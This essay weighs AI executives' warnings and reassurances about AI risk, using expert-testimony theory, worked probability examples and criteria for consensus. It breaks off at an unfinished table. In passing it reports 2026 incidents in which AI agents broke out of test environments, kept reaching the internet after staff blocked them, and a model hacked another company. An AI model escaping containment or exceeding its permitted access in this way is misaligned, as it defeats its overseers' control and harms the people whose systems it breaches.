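Even people who don't share LeCun's doubts about LLMs can argue for waiting, because early safety work may be designed for the wrong systems. Someone who designed defences in 2015 had to guess what advanced AI would look like, and even Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too soon. Waiting also lets people learn whether a problem is real and which fixes work, and it spares them the effort of fixing problems that never appear.

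Delay also has drawbacks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Zuckerberg expects AI to help scientists cure diseases sooner. He also warns that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead over foreign developers, but he accepts that taking more time over new risks may be safer where the lead is more than a few months.

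The harm from a slowdown depends on what slows down. Huang fears slower adoption of AI, while Amodei wants slower growth in what the most advanced models can do. At Dreamforce, Amodei said that even if development froze immediately, people would be using only about 5–10% of the value they could get from AI (TechRadar). That percentage is a guess by an interested party, but the distinction between adoption and capability is sound. Hospitals and businesses could keep finding uses for existing models while developers took longer over the next ones. The case against delay is stronger when the slowdown is long, or when a benefit such as a new medicine needs a more capable model.

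People who want to act early reply that some failures cannot be repaired. If an open model turned out to give serious help to a weapon-maker, for instance, its developer could fix the next version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone who rents enough computing power can already run versions of leading Chinese open models without their guardrails.

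Their other reply is that preparation can take longer than the warning allows, because a government has to write a law, hire people who understand the technology and persuade other governments to do the same. Hassabis compared AI with climate change, where he said the international community took too long to coordinate a response. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said. Bengio likewise worries that society isn't ready for what is coming, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

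LeCun would answer that AI improves gradually, so there will be time. This is a factual disagreement that the general argument for waiting cannot settle. If systems become dangerous in small steps, engineers will have a warning at each step and can learn from it. But if recursive self-improvement compresses several years of progress into a few months, the warning may come too late to write a law or even train inspectors.

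### An illustrative calculation

A two-period example with invented numbers shows what the two sides would need to agree on. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, which would cause a loss of 1,000 if nobody acted. Prevention costs 20, whether paid for now or later.

Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of appearing and would cause a loss of 1,000, and that acting costs 20, now or later. If acting now removes 80% of the loss, its expected cost is 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 40. People who wait pay the 20 only if the problem appears. If late action removes 70% of the loss, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (20 + 300) = 32, so waiting is better even though late action works less well. If late action removes only 40% of the loss, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (20 + 600) = 62, so acting now is better.

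With these numbers the two choices cost the same when late action removes 62% of the loss. More generally, let *p* be the probability of the problem, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of prevention, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of the loss that early and late action remove. Acting now costs *C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L*, while waiting costs *p*[*C* + (1 − *b*)*L*]. Waiting is therefore cheaper whenever *a* − *b* is less than *C*(1 − *p*)/(*pL*). Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives these results:

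| Assumptions | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Late action removes 70% of the loss | 40 | 32 |
| Late action removes 40% | 40 | 62 |
| Late action removes 40%, and early action only 50% | 70 | 62 |
| Late action removes 70%, but the loss is 10,000 | 220 | 302 |
| Late action removes 40%, but the probability is only 1% | 22 | 6.2 |

The row where early action removes only 50% represents the worry that early work will target the wrong systems. The targeting can be so poor that waiting is better even though late repairs are weak. The row with a loss of 10,000 shows why repairs that usually work don't reassure people who fear extinction. The last row is close to LeCun's position. If the problem is improbable enough, the quality of late repairs hardly matters. A very large loss can reverse that result too, so someone who relies on a low probability also has to say how bad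 the worst outcome could be.

Huang and Zuckerberg favor dealing with risks as they appear mainly because they expect this to work well, while Amodei expects it to work badly against very capable systems. Among people who accept that a serious problem is reasonably likely, the disagreement is therefore largely about how well problems can be fixed after they appear.

The example leaves out an intermediate choice, which is to spend a little now on making late action more effective, by training inspectors or agreeing on how to verify a slowdown. If spending 5 now raised the effectiveness of late action from 40% to 70%, the total expected cost would be 5 + 32 = 37, which is less than the cost of either acting fully now or waiting unprepared. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for roughly this kind of preparation. Someone can support that request and still agree with Huang that restrictions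 should wait until a danger has appeared.

### What the incidents of 2026 say about late repairs

Both sides cite the Hugging Face breach. LeCun, who blames the sandboxes, told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". Huang links the year's incidents to companies' move from laboratory experiments to products, where safety matters more. Both men treat the faults as ordinary ones that companies will learn to avoid. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities afterwards. If defenders can use the same kind of technology as attackers, repairs made after an attack should improve as AI does.

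Amodei, by contrast, takes the breach as a warning of what more capable agents could do. LeCun's explanation does not fully address this concern, because companies may still fail to prevent a preventable fault. LeCun says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher has made a similar criticism. Hiring the right people should improve results, but the lack of expertise is a reason to doubt that companies can be left to judge when their own systems are under control.

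On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company days before the essay appeared. These cases weaken the claim that each developer's incentives are enough to prevent harm, but they provide less evidence about whether companies can fix failures after they appear. Judging that requires knowing whether the same kind of failure returned after a company tried to fix it. The best evidence comes from OpenAI before the July attack, when its agents kept finding ways to the internet after staff closed their message board.

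All these incidents were also recoverable. An engineer can replace a stolen password and rebuild a compromised machine, so a good record with break-ins would support Huang and Zuckerberg on cybersecurity. It would be much weaker evidence about biological weapons. Zuckerberg proposes to change course there if harmful examples emerge, but the first such example could be an epidemic.

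## The view that the warnings say little about the risk

Some people think that what executives on either side say is poor evidence about the dangers of AI, because an executive might say the same thing whatever he knew. People can hold this view and still believe that AI is dangerous. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks can be real but argues that the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

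Critics give four reasons to discount the warnings. Warnings can lead to rules that handicap rivals, they advertise the product's power, and they draw attention away from the harm AI does today. The fourth reason is that several founders chose this work because they already feared AI, so their agreement is unsurprising. Critics can make this last argument without accusing anyone of insincerity, and it needs a different answer from the other three.

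### Rules that handicap rivals

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI "czar", attacked Amodei's September essay within days. "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic," he wrote, as Kalley Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Sacks suspected a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) takes his side and gives the example of America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years.

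Capture can work through fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that audits and resident evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Exposure to product liability instead grows with the use and effects of what a company sells. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers liability to a system of official approval.

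Other critics object to who would write and enforce the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Amodei had suggested METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, as outside evaluators, and critics told Huang and Isaac that both might have too many ties to Anthropic. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the regulators "can't be anyone they know". This is a fair demand whatever Amodei's motives are, because an evaluator who depends on a company's friends may go easy on that company.

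The fixed-cost argument depends on which companies the rules would cover. Under Amodei's November plan, only developers at or near the frontier would have to comply, so most start-ups would pay nothing. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, makes the narrower complaint that a company still trying to reach the frontier would carry the same overhead as Anthropic with far less money. According to Townhall, Meta is the most exposed rival, but Townhall also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford an audit. A rule that open models could not satisfy, such as a duty to withdraw a dangerous model after its release, would hurt Meta much more.

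People who doubt the capture theory point out that AI companies have fought rules that might have kept competitors out. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But a company can oppose one law because it hopes for another that suits it better. The companies' opposition therefore refutes the idea that big developers would welcome any regulation, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that they want to write the rules themselves.

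A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public in October 2026. According to Tech Trenches, the federal government could have halted a model only by showing in court that it was about to kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. The bill was much lighter than what Amodei proposed publicly six weeks later, which is a reason to doubt how firmly Anthropic holds the rules claim. It also fits poorly with the capture theory, because a law that rarely stops anyone would do little to keep out competitors.

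Sacks also has a simpler objection, that the companies can slow down if they want to. He wrote that the easiest way for companies that fear superintelligence to avoid it would be to agree among themselves not to develop it. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as a challenge to the companies' need for government approval. The companies answer that whoever slows down alone loses ground to the rest. This is plausible, but a company trying to protect its lead could give the same answer, so it doesn't settle the question of their motives.

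### Fear as advertising

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks companies asking for so much investment have to present their technology as the most powerful in history. He jokes that a technology that could end civilization can surely "handle some work emails on your behalf". He wrote this in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

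Executives make the same accusation against each other. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public, saying it was too good at finding security flaws, and gave access to only 11 organisations. Altman called this fear-based marketing. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and nearly dropped it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million if he accepts you as a customer. Altman granted that some safety concerns were legitimate, and three months later he supported the employees' letter. In September Jensen Huang said he suspected that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Altman competes with Anthropic and Huang's business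 depends on AI continuing to grow, so their accusations also need discounting.

The technology writer Om Malik objected to the name of Anthropic's model, Mythos. In On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), he argues that a mythos is a story people receive rather than verify. A product's name is weak evidence of anything, but his complaint is reasonable whenever a company announces a danger that no outsider can examine. In this case, 11 organisations could at least try the model, including some that compete with Anthropic, such as Google.

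Tech Trenches bases its argument on timing. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay, and his November essay came out eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blog concludes that "every verse has landed next to a product launch or a financing event" this year, but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this. The pattern is less striking than it looks, because these companies often launch products and raise money. If a company has one such event a month, and "next to" means within ten days before or after, then about 70% of randomly chosen dates would qualify. The blog also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the November essay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed.

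For years, leaders of most of the largest technology companies played down the danger of AI, which is not what one would expect if fear helped sell it. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Nadella was unworried in 2023. Their record is a good answer to the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but a weaker answer to the charge against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had less to sell than Amazon or Microsoft and may have had a greater need for a dramatic story to tell investors.

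The two companies' public statements don't fit a sales campaign very well. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and in November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Both men softened their message while their companies were raising a great deal of money. The alarm returned in 2026, as the companies' share sales approached and agents broke out of their test environments. Either development could explain the new tone.

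Fear also puts customers off. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular, and when he studied more than seventy television commercials for it, he found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies seem to leave extinction out of their advertising.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics think that talk of extinction is useful to companies because it crowds out other complaints. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a reply to all these theories about motives, describes the idea as competition for newspaper space, in which extinction takes space that might have gone to plagiarism and water use. The argument only requires that attention be scarce, as it often is in a legislature with little time for technology, so it can hold even if the warnings are true.

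The warnings would have worked badly, however, as a plan for avoiding scrutiny. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Townhall reports that within days Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI. A company that hoped to escape copyright lawsuits would not obviously gain from a new regulator. Talking about present harms can also help a company that wants to avoid rules about future ones, as when Meta said in 2024 that it concentrated on the risks visible today. The danger a company prefers to discuss is some evidence of where it feels exposed, but very little evidence of which danger is greater.

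### Founders who were already worried

The selection argument is harder to answer because it applies even if the leaders mean what they say. Huang and Isaac report that worried people at companies such as Anthropic often explain their work by saying that progress is inevitable and that they are best suited to build AI with safety in mind. If fear of AI led people to found AI companies, the founders would be fearful whether or not the fear was justified.

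A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 100 fear AI and 900 don't. If one in ten of those who fear AI founds an AI company, but only one in a hundred of the others does, 10 of the 19 founders will fear AI. That is more than half of the founders, compared with a tenth of the researchers.

Sacks could not see why Amodei would run a frontier AI developer while believing that the technology "is going to end humanity", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Running one makes sense for someone who thinks that others will build AI anyway and be less careful. This belief is also convenient for an ambitious person, so it helps to know when the founders began to fear AI.

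Amodei and Altman both voiced well-documented concerns about AI before they had a product, so those early warnings could not have been advertising for one. According to Alexander, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei's 2026 essays contain much the same idea. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) confirms that Altman published his call for government regulation in the first week of March 2015. OpenAI was founded nine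 months later.

These dates make it much harder to believe that the founders invented their fears for profit, but they also strengthen the selection argument. A belief that Amodei held in 2013 cannot have come from anything he saw in Anthropic's laboratory, so it reflects no inside information and is hardly evidence about the models of 2026.

Altman's posts also show how much the early warners owed to each other. At the end of *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, among them "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". In the first post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Altman's and Amodei's warnings, two of the most prominent today, therefore come partly from the same conversations and probably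 from the same book.

A change of mind is more informative than an opinion a person arrived with. Selection can explain why Amodei was worried when he arrived, but not why he went from thinking a pause was pointless in 2023 to wanting a slowdown in 2026. Something he saw in between may have persuaded him, but his company's commercial position had also changed, so the shift is only suggestive.

The other reply to selection is to look for people who have no stake. Hinton and Bengio share the founders' concern without running AI companies, and several former employees gave up money to voice theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, Alexander writes. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit,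 has spoken of a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. These people are probably not giving warnings to sell something. Still, Kokotajlo and Christiano had chosen to work at OpenAI, and Christiano had been on its safety team, so selection affects them as well.

Coxon is a more disputed case. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Townhall points out that he had been at Anthropic for no more than four months, and that the first accounts to promote his post belonged to groups that had received money from a fund that directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Townhall takes this as a sign that Anthropic's owners are behind the campaign to regulate it. An innocent explanation fits just as well, since someone who fears AI may both invest in the company he considers most careful and donate to groups that share his fear. Even then, the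 groups and the company are not independent of each other.

### The same suspicion applied to reassurance

For every argument about motive, there is a similar one about people who say the danger is small. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so a general slowdown could reduce his sales. In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that month against leaving AI safety to "a handful of frontier labs". Zuckerberg sells models, and the plans he rejects would require him to slow down. LeCun runs a company that is building an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if people think poorly of those models.

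Zuckerberg seems to have had political reasons to reassure people about AI long before the present dispute. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which he tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want policymakers "getting the impression that companies like Facebook would do the world harm". This is direct evidence of a motive to reassure, the kind of evidence that critics of Anthropic look for in its warnings, but it does not show that Zuckerberg was wrong. He may have believed that Musk was misleading people. His opinion is also as old as Altman's, so by the test of dates it deserves similar credit for sincerity.

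Politicians and their advisers have their own interests. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" and that political actors gain from amplifying fear in an election season (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He was advising a president who wanted American companies to keep their lead over China and who gained if voters stayed calm.

Discounting only the warnings would therefore bias a reader towards reassurance. Discounting both the warnings and the reassurances leaves the reader with less evidence, but it doesn't show that the truth is somewhere between them.

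### How an outsider can judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the general form of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who cannot evaluate a technical question can reasonably trust one expert over another. He found five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's;
- how many other experts agree;
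- credentials, and other experts' opinions of the two;
- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's record on earlier questions.

Together, they help a novice judge whether a speaker is competent on the question, whether he is sincere, and whether his opinion adds anything to those already heard.

Expertise is specific to a field. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs in a domain and can use them to answer new questions there. He sets aside people whose expertise is only a skill, such as violinists and billiards players. AI developers have a good deal of both skill and knowledge, since they know how to train a model and know facts about its behaviour that nobody outside has seen. But whether AI will cause a catastrophe also depends on how criminals use it, how fast defenders repair their systems and what governments do. A security specialist or a historian of arms control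 may know more about these matters than the person who built the model.

In a 2023 interview with *The New Yorker*, Huang relied too heavily on his expertise when he dismissed a question about AI making humanity obsolete. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there", he said, comparing AI to a microwave oven. But someone can know exactly how a printing press works without knowing what people will print. The same limit applies to Amodei's estimate of the economic damage that a swarm of agents might do. He knows the agents very well, but the damage also depends on the internet's defences.

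Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. He gives the example of an eclipse on a given day in 2130, which only a specialist can predict but anyone can check when the day comes. Some of Altman's predictions from 2015 can now be checked this way. He expected that superhuman AI would come from "a group of very smart people with a lot of resources" rather than from a lone inventor, and that American companies would probably take part. The industry has developed along those lines, though superhuman AI itself hasn't arrived. But Tech Trenches recalls that in 2019 OpenAI thought its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. That caution looks excessive now that anyone can download far more capable models.

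It is hard to judge forecasters by their predictions of extinction, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them. If Huang's "0% chance" for 2030 turns out to be right, a forecast of 2% will have been nearly as accurate. Predictions of smaller events are more useful. Readers can check Amodei's example of a botnet attack within 6–12 months by the autumn of 2027, although he said only that such an attack could happen.

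Most of the public argument is about whether AI leaders are sincere, but Goldman points out that interests can distort an opinion without any lying. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofits sponsored them and 5% of the time when drug companies did. The difference need not mean that anyone faked a result, since companies may sponsor studies of the drugs they already think most promising, but a reader who knows the sponsor can still partly predict the conclusion. AI leaders similarly have a stake in their own opinions, so the head of a safety-minded company and the head of a chip company could both be honest and still err in the direction that suits them.

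A whole field can share a bias too. Goldman mentions research communities that habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding. Academic and nonprofit researchers who study AI risk don't sell models, but their grants depend on the risk seeming important.

When both experts have interests at stake, a novice can still judge them by how they argue. An expert who answers the other's points while his own go unanswered shows some sign of knowing more. Goldman warns that polish and quickness can create the same impression, which is a serious problem when the experts speak to audiences for a living. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and doubts that assessing the speakers will reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgment. That pessimism seems at least partly right in the debate over AI, where people with similar credentials disagree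 completely. Assessing the speakers can help a novice decide how far to change their opinion, but often it justifies only a small change.

### What a warning is worth: an illustrative calculation

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts by giving a 20% probability to the hypothesis that an executive's private evidence, such as unpublished test results, points to serious danger.

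The executive now issues a warning. Suppose he would do so with probability 0.8 if his evidence pointed to danger, but also with probability 0.6 if it did not, because warnings attract investors or because he has been worried since 2013. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The outsider's 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying these by 1.33 gives odds of 0.33, which is a probability of 0.33/1.33 = 25%. The warning has raised the outsider's belief by five percentage points.

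Suppose instead that giving a warning would harm someone who did not mean it, so the executive would give one with probability 0.1 if he had no alarming evidence. The ratio is then 8, the odds rise to 2, and the outsider's belief rises to 67%. Economists call such a statement a *costly signal*. The warning is stronger evidence only because the executive would seldom give it when there is no danger, since he is as likely as before to give it when there is.

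Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, comes closer than its essays to a warning that could hurt the company. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month and that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, believes the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. How much the companies' warnings hurt them in general depends on what they do as well as what they publish.

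The same method works for reassurance. Suppose a chip seller would reassure the public with probability 0.9 if his evidence were harmless and 0.7 if it pointed to danger. His reassurance has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and lowers the outsider's belief in danger from 20% to 16%. If he warned instead, the ratio would be 0.3/0.1, or 3, and the outsider's belief would rise from 20% to 43%. A warning from someone who profits when the public is calm is therefore much stronger evidence than one from someone known for worrying.

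| Statement | Probability if the evidence points to danger | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that is likely either way | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Warning that would be costly to fake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Reassurance from a chip seller | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Warning from a chip seller | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 43% |

Several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. Suppose five executives each have their own evidence on the same question, and each gives a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If the warnings are independent, apart from responding to the same facts, the ratios multiply to about 4.2, and the outsider's belief should rise from 20% to about 51%. If all five executives repeat one source, the outsider has in effect heard one warning, and his belief should rise only to 25%.

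### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman proves this last point for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y always adopts X's opinion, both probabilities are 1 and the fraction equals 1, so Y's agreement changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if Y adopts X's opinion only 40% of the time, but just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds weight only if he would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong, perhaps because he ran his own experiment or looked for flaws in X's reasoning.

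Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and thinks that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might sometimes count as evidence. If Y examined several experts carefully before deciding to follow X, Y's choice is a sign that X is reliable, even if Y never studied the question. For example, if an engineer listened to Amodei's arguments and those of his critics, then turned down other jobs to work for him, that is some evidence in Amodei's favour, but it is not evidence if the engineer joined Anthropic because it paid well and picked up its opinions at work.

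AI leaders' warnings are only partly independent of one another. Altman's and Amodei's early fears overlap heavily, and when OpenAI and Anthropic both published essays on 30 November 2026, Tech Trenches called the result a chorus rather than a consensus. But each company runs its own tests on its own models, so their recent evidence is more independent than their original beliefs. If the five warnings in the example came from two independent sources, belief would rise to about 31%, well short of 51%. The reassurances are not fully independent either. LeCun was Zuckerberg's chief AI scientist for years, and Metz writes that when Zuckerberg tried to quieten Musk in 2014, he brought some of his own researchers to help.

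Even the 67% in the example is the probability that the executive's evidence points to serious danger, not the probability that AI will cause a disaster. Evidence can mislead an honest insider in either direction. A model that behaves alarmingly in an artificial test may behave harmlessly in normal use, or staff may see a warning sign and underestimate it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

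## What would count as a consensus

A consensus is agreement among nearly all qualified people on a stated proposition. A majority can fall well short of a consensus. If seven in ten doctors recommend an operation, most patients would still want to know why the other three don't. People sometimes also mistake a negotiated text for a consensus, although its signatories may believe different things. They can make the same mistake with a slogan that each speaker understands differently.

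### How much dissent a consensus can survive

To look for a scientific consensus on climate change, the historian Naomi Oreskes sorted 928 abstracts of papers published between 1993 and 2003 by whether they accepted that human activity was warming the planet. Three quarters accepted it explicitly or implicitly, a quarter dealt with methods or past climates and took no position, and none disagreed. Her method is hard to use on AI leaders, who mostly publish essays and posts without peer review. Even if we ignored every leader who took no position, Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun would still openly oppose the slow-down claim.

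Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, counts an agreement among experts as a consensus only if nobody dissents. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks this is too strict. He imagines 100 experts who are each 95% likely to accept a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 accept it is only about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. He thinks there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists still deny it, because universities teach it as fact, doctors base treatment on it and the deniers have almost no influence. By his test, AI leaders have no consensus on slowing down, because the people who oppose it run some of the industry's largest companies.

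Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a "scientific fact". He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. The standard is very high, and whether a claim meets it depends on who is polled. In a pilot poll described in Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus*, only 93.2% of the scientists who took part agreed that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. Hardly any virologist would dispute that claim, but the poll also included physicists and others with no special knowledge of viruses.

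A percentage threshold also needs a large group. Among 13 company heads, one dissenter is nearly 8%, so a 95% rule would require all 13 to agree, which is the same as Tucker's unanimity.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, so Tucker asks what best explains their agreement. He thinks shared knowledge is a much better explanation than its rivals if the agreement is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous". The last condition means that the people who agree share no other trait, such as an ideology or a financial interest, that could explain their agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity does not meet the first condition, since those who rejected it risked being sent to a labour camp.

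Miller objects that different biases can push different people towards the same mistake. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was usually a bacterium. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from one course of antibiotics. These influences were largely separate, but they all pushed towards the wrong answer. Similarly, one AI leader might call for a slowdown because he has feared AI since his youth, and another because it would help him keep his lead. Their agreement would be partly a coincidence.

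Miller therefore proposes three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The members share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim.
- Different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the group has not ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, including in who pays them.

A consensus would require AI leaders to mean the same thing when they say advanced AI is risky, and those who say it don't fully agree on what the risk is. Amodei mainly means misaligned systems, while Zuckerberg mainly means concentrated power, so a measure that reassured one could alarm the other.

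Diversity is a bigger problem. Miller imagines that every study of passive smoking finds it harmless, using several methods that all seem sound, and that a reader then learns that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The reader now has good reason to doubt the conclusion, even though the studies haven't changed. AI leaders all have a financial stake in AI by definition. Even if they all agreed, they would not meet Miller's standard unless university scientists, security specialists and others without that stake agreed too.

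Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's view that diversity isn't essential. Stegenga thinks that sufficiently rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose and that too much diversity can be a hindrance. This is plausible for a drug trial, where researchers largely agree on what a good study looks like, but less so for forecasts about systems that nobody has built, where much depends on judgment.

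The same review includes a criticism of Oreskes that also applies to AI. She trusts the consensus on climate change because the theory has the marks of good science, such as successful predictions and support from several kinds of evidence. A reader who can check those marks doesn't need to count scientists. Most people who ask what AI leaders think can't check the evidence, so the social conditions matter more for them.

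### Joint statements and shared slogans

In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They seemed to agree, but in private they disagreed considerably about how much exposure was safe. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines how the group reached its common position. According to Miller, who draws on Beatty's work, the geneticists hid their differences because they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. A blog post, *Masking Expert Disagreement*, quotes Beatty's comparison with parents who settle their differences in private to give a child one piece of advice.

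Experts can also avoid disagreement by choosing vague words. Miller's example is the document governments agreed to at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. It used terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights", which delegations could interpret as they liked. This let countries act together as if they agreed, which has practical value, but an outsider could not infer from the text that they shared any particular belief.

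Industry leaders use the word "pace" to mean different things. Amodei, Altman, Nadella, Huang and Zuckerberg have all used it with approval, though Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown and Huang was advising only companies that felt out of control. All five could sign a statement in favour of a responsible pace without taking a position on whether AI should advance more slowly than it does now.

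One remedy is to publish the disagreement. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that demanding near-unanimity harms scientific discussion because it tempts a group to hide its dissenters. They think a conclusion deserves authority when the group has deliberated well, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss makes the group deliberate better. They recommend that a group accept a joint position and report accurately how many members still disagree. The employees' letter of July 2026 partly did this by printing signatories' comments, but people who refused to sign had no place to explain why.

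### A numerical rule

A *Delphi study* is a survey in rounds, in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 specialists in AI risk and set a rule for consensus in advance. When experts rated something on a five-point scale, at least 90% of the answers had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, or the average of the middle two.)

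Suppose ten leaders rate the sentence "AI should advance more slowly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their ratings are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Seven of the ten agree, so a journalist could truthfully write that most of them want a slowdown. But the median is 4, and only seven ratings (70%) are within one point of it and only three (30%) equal it, so the group fails both parts of the rule.

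| Ten invented ratings | Median | Within one point | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
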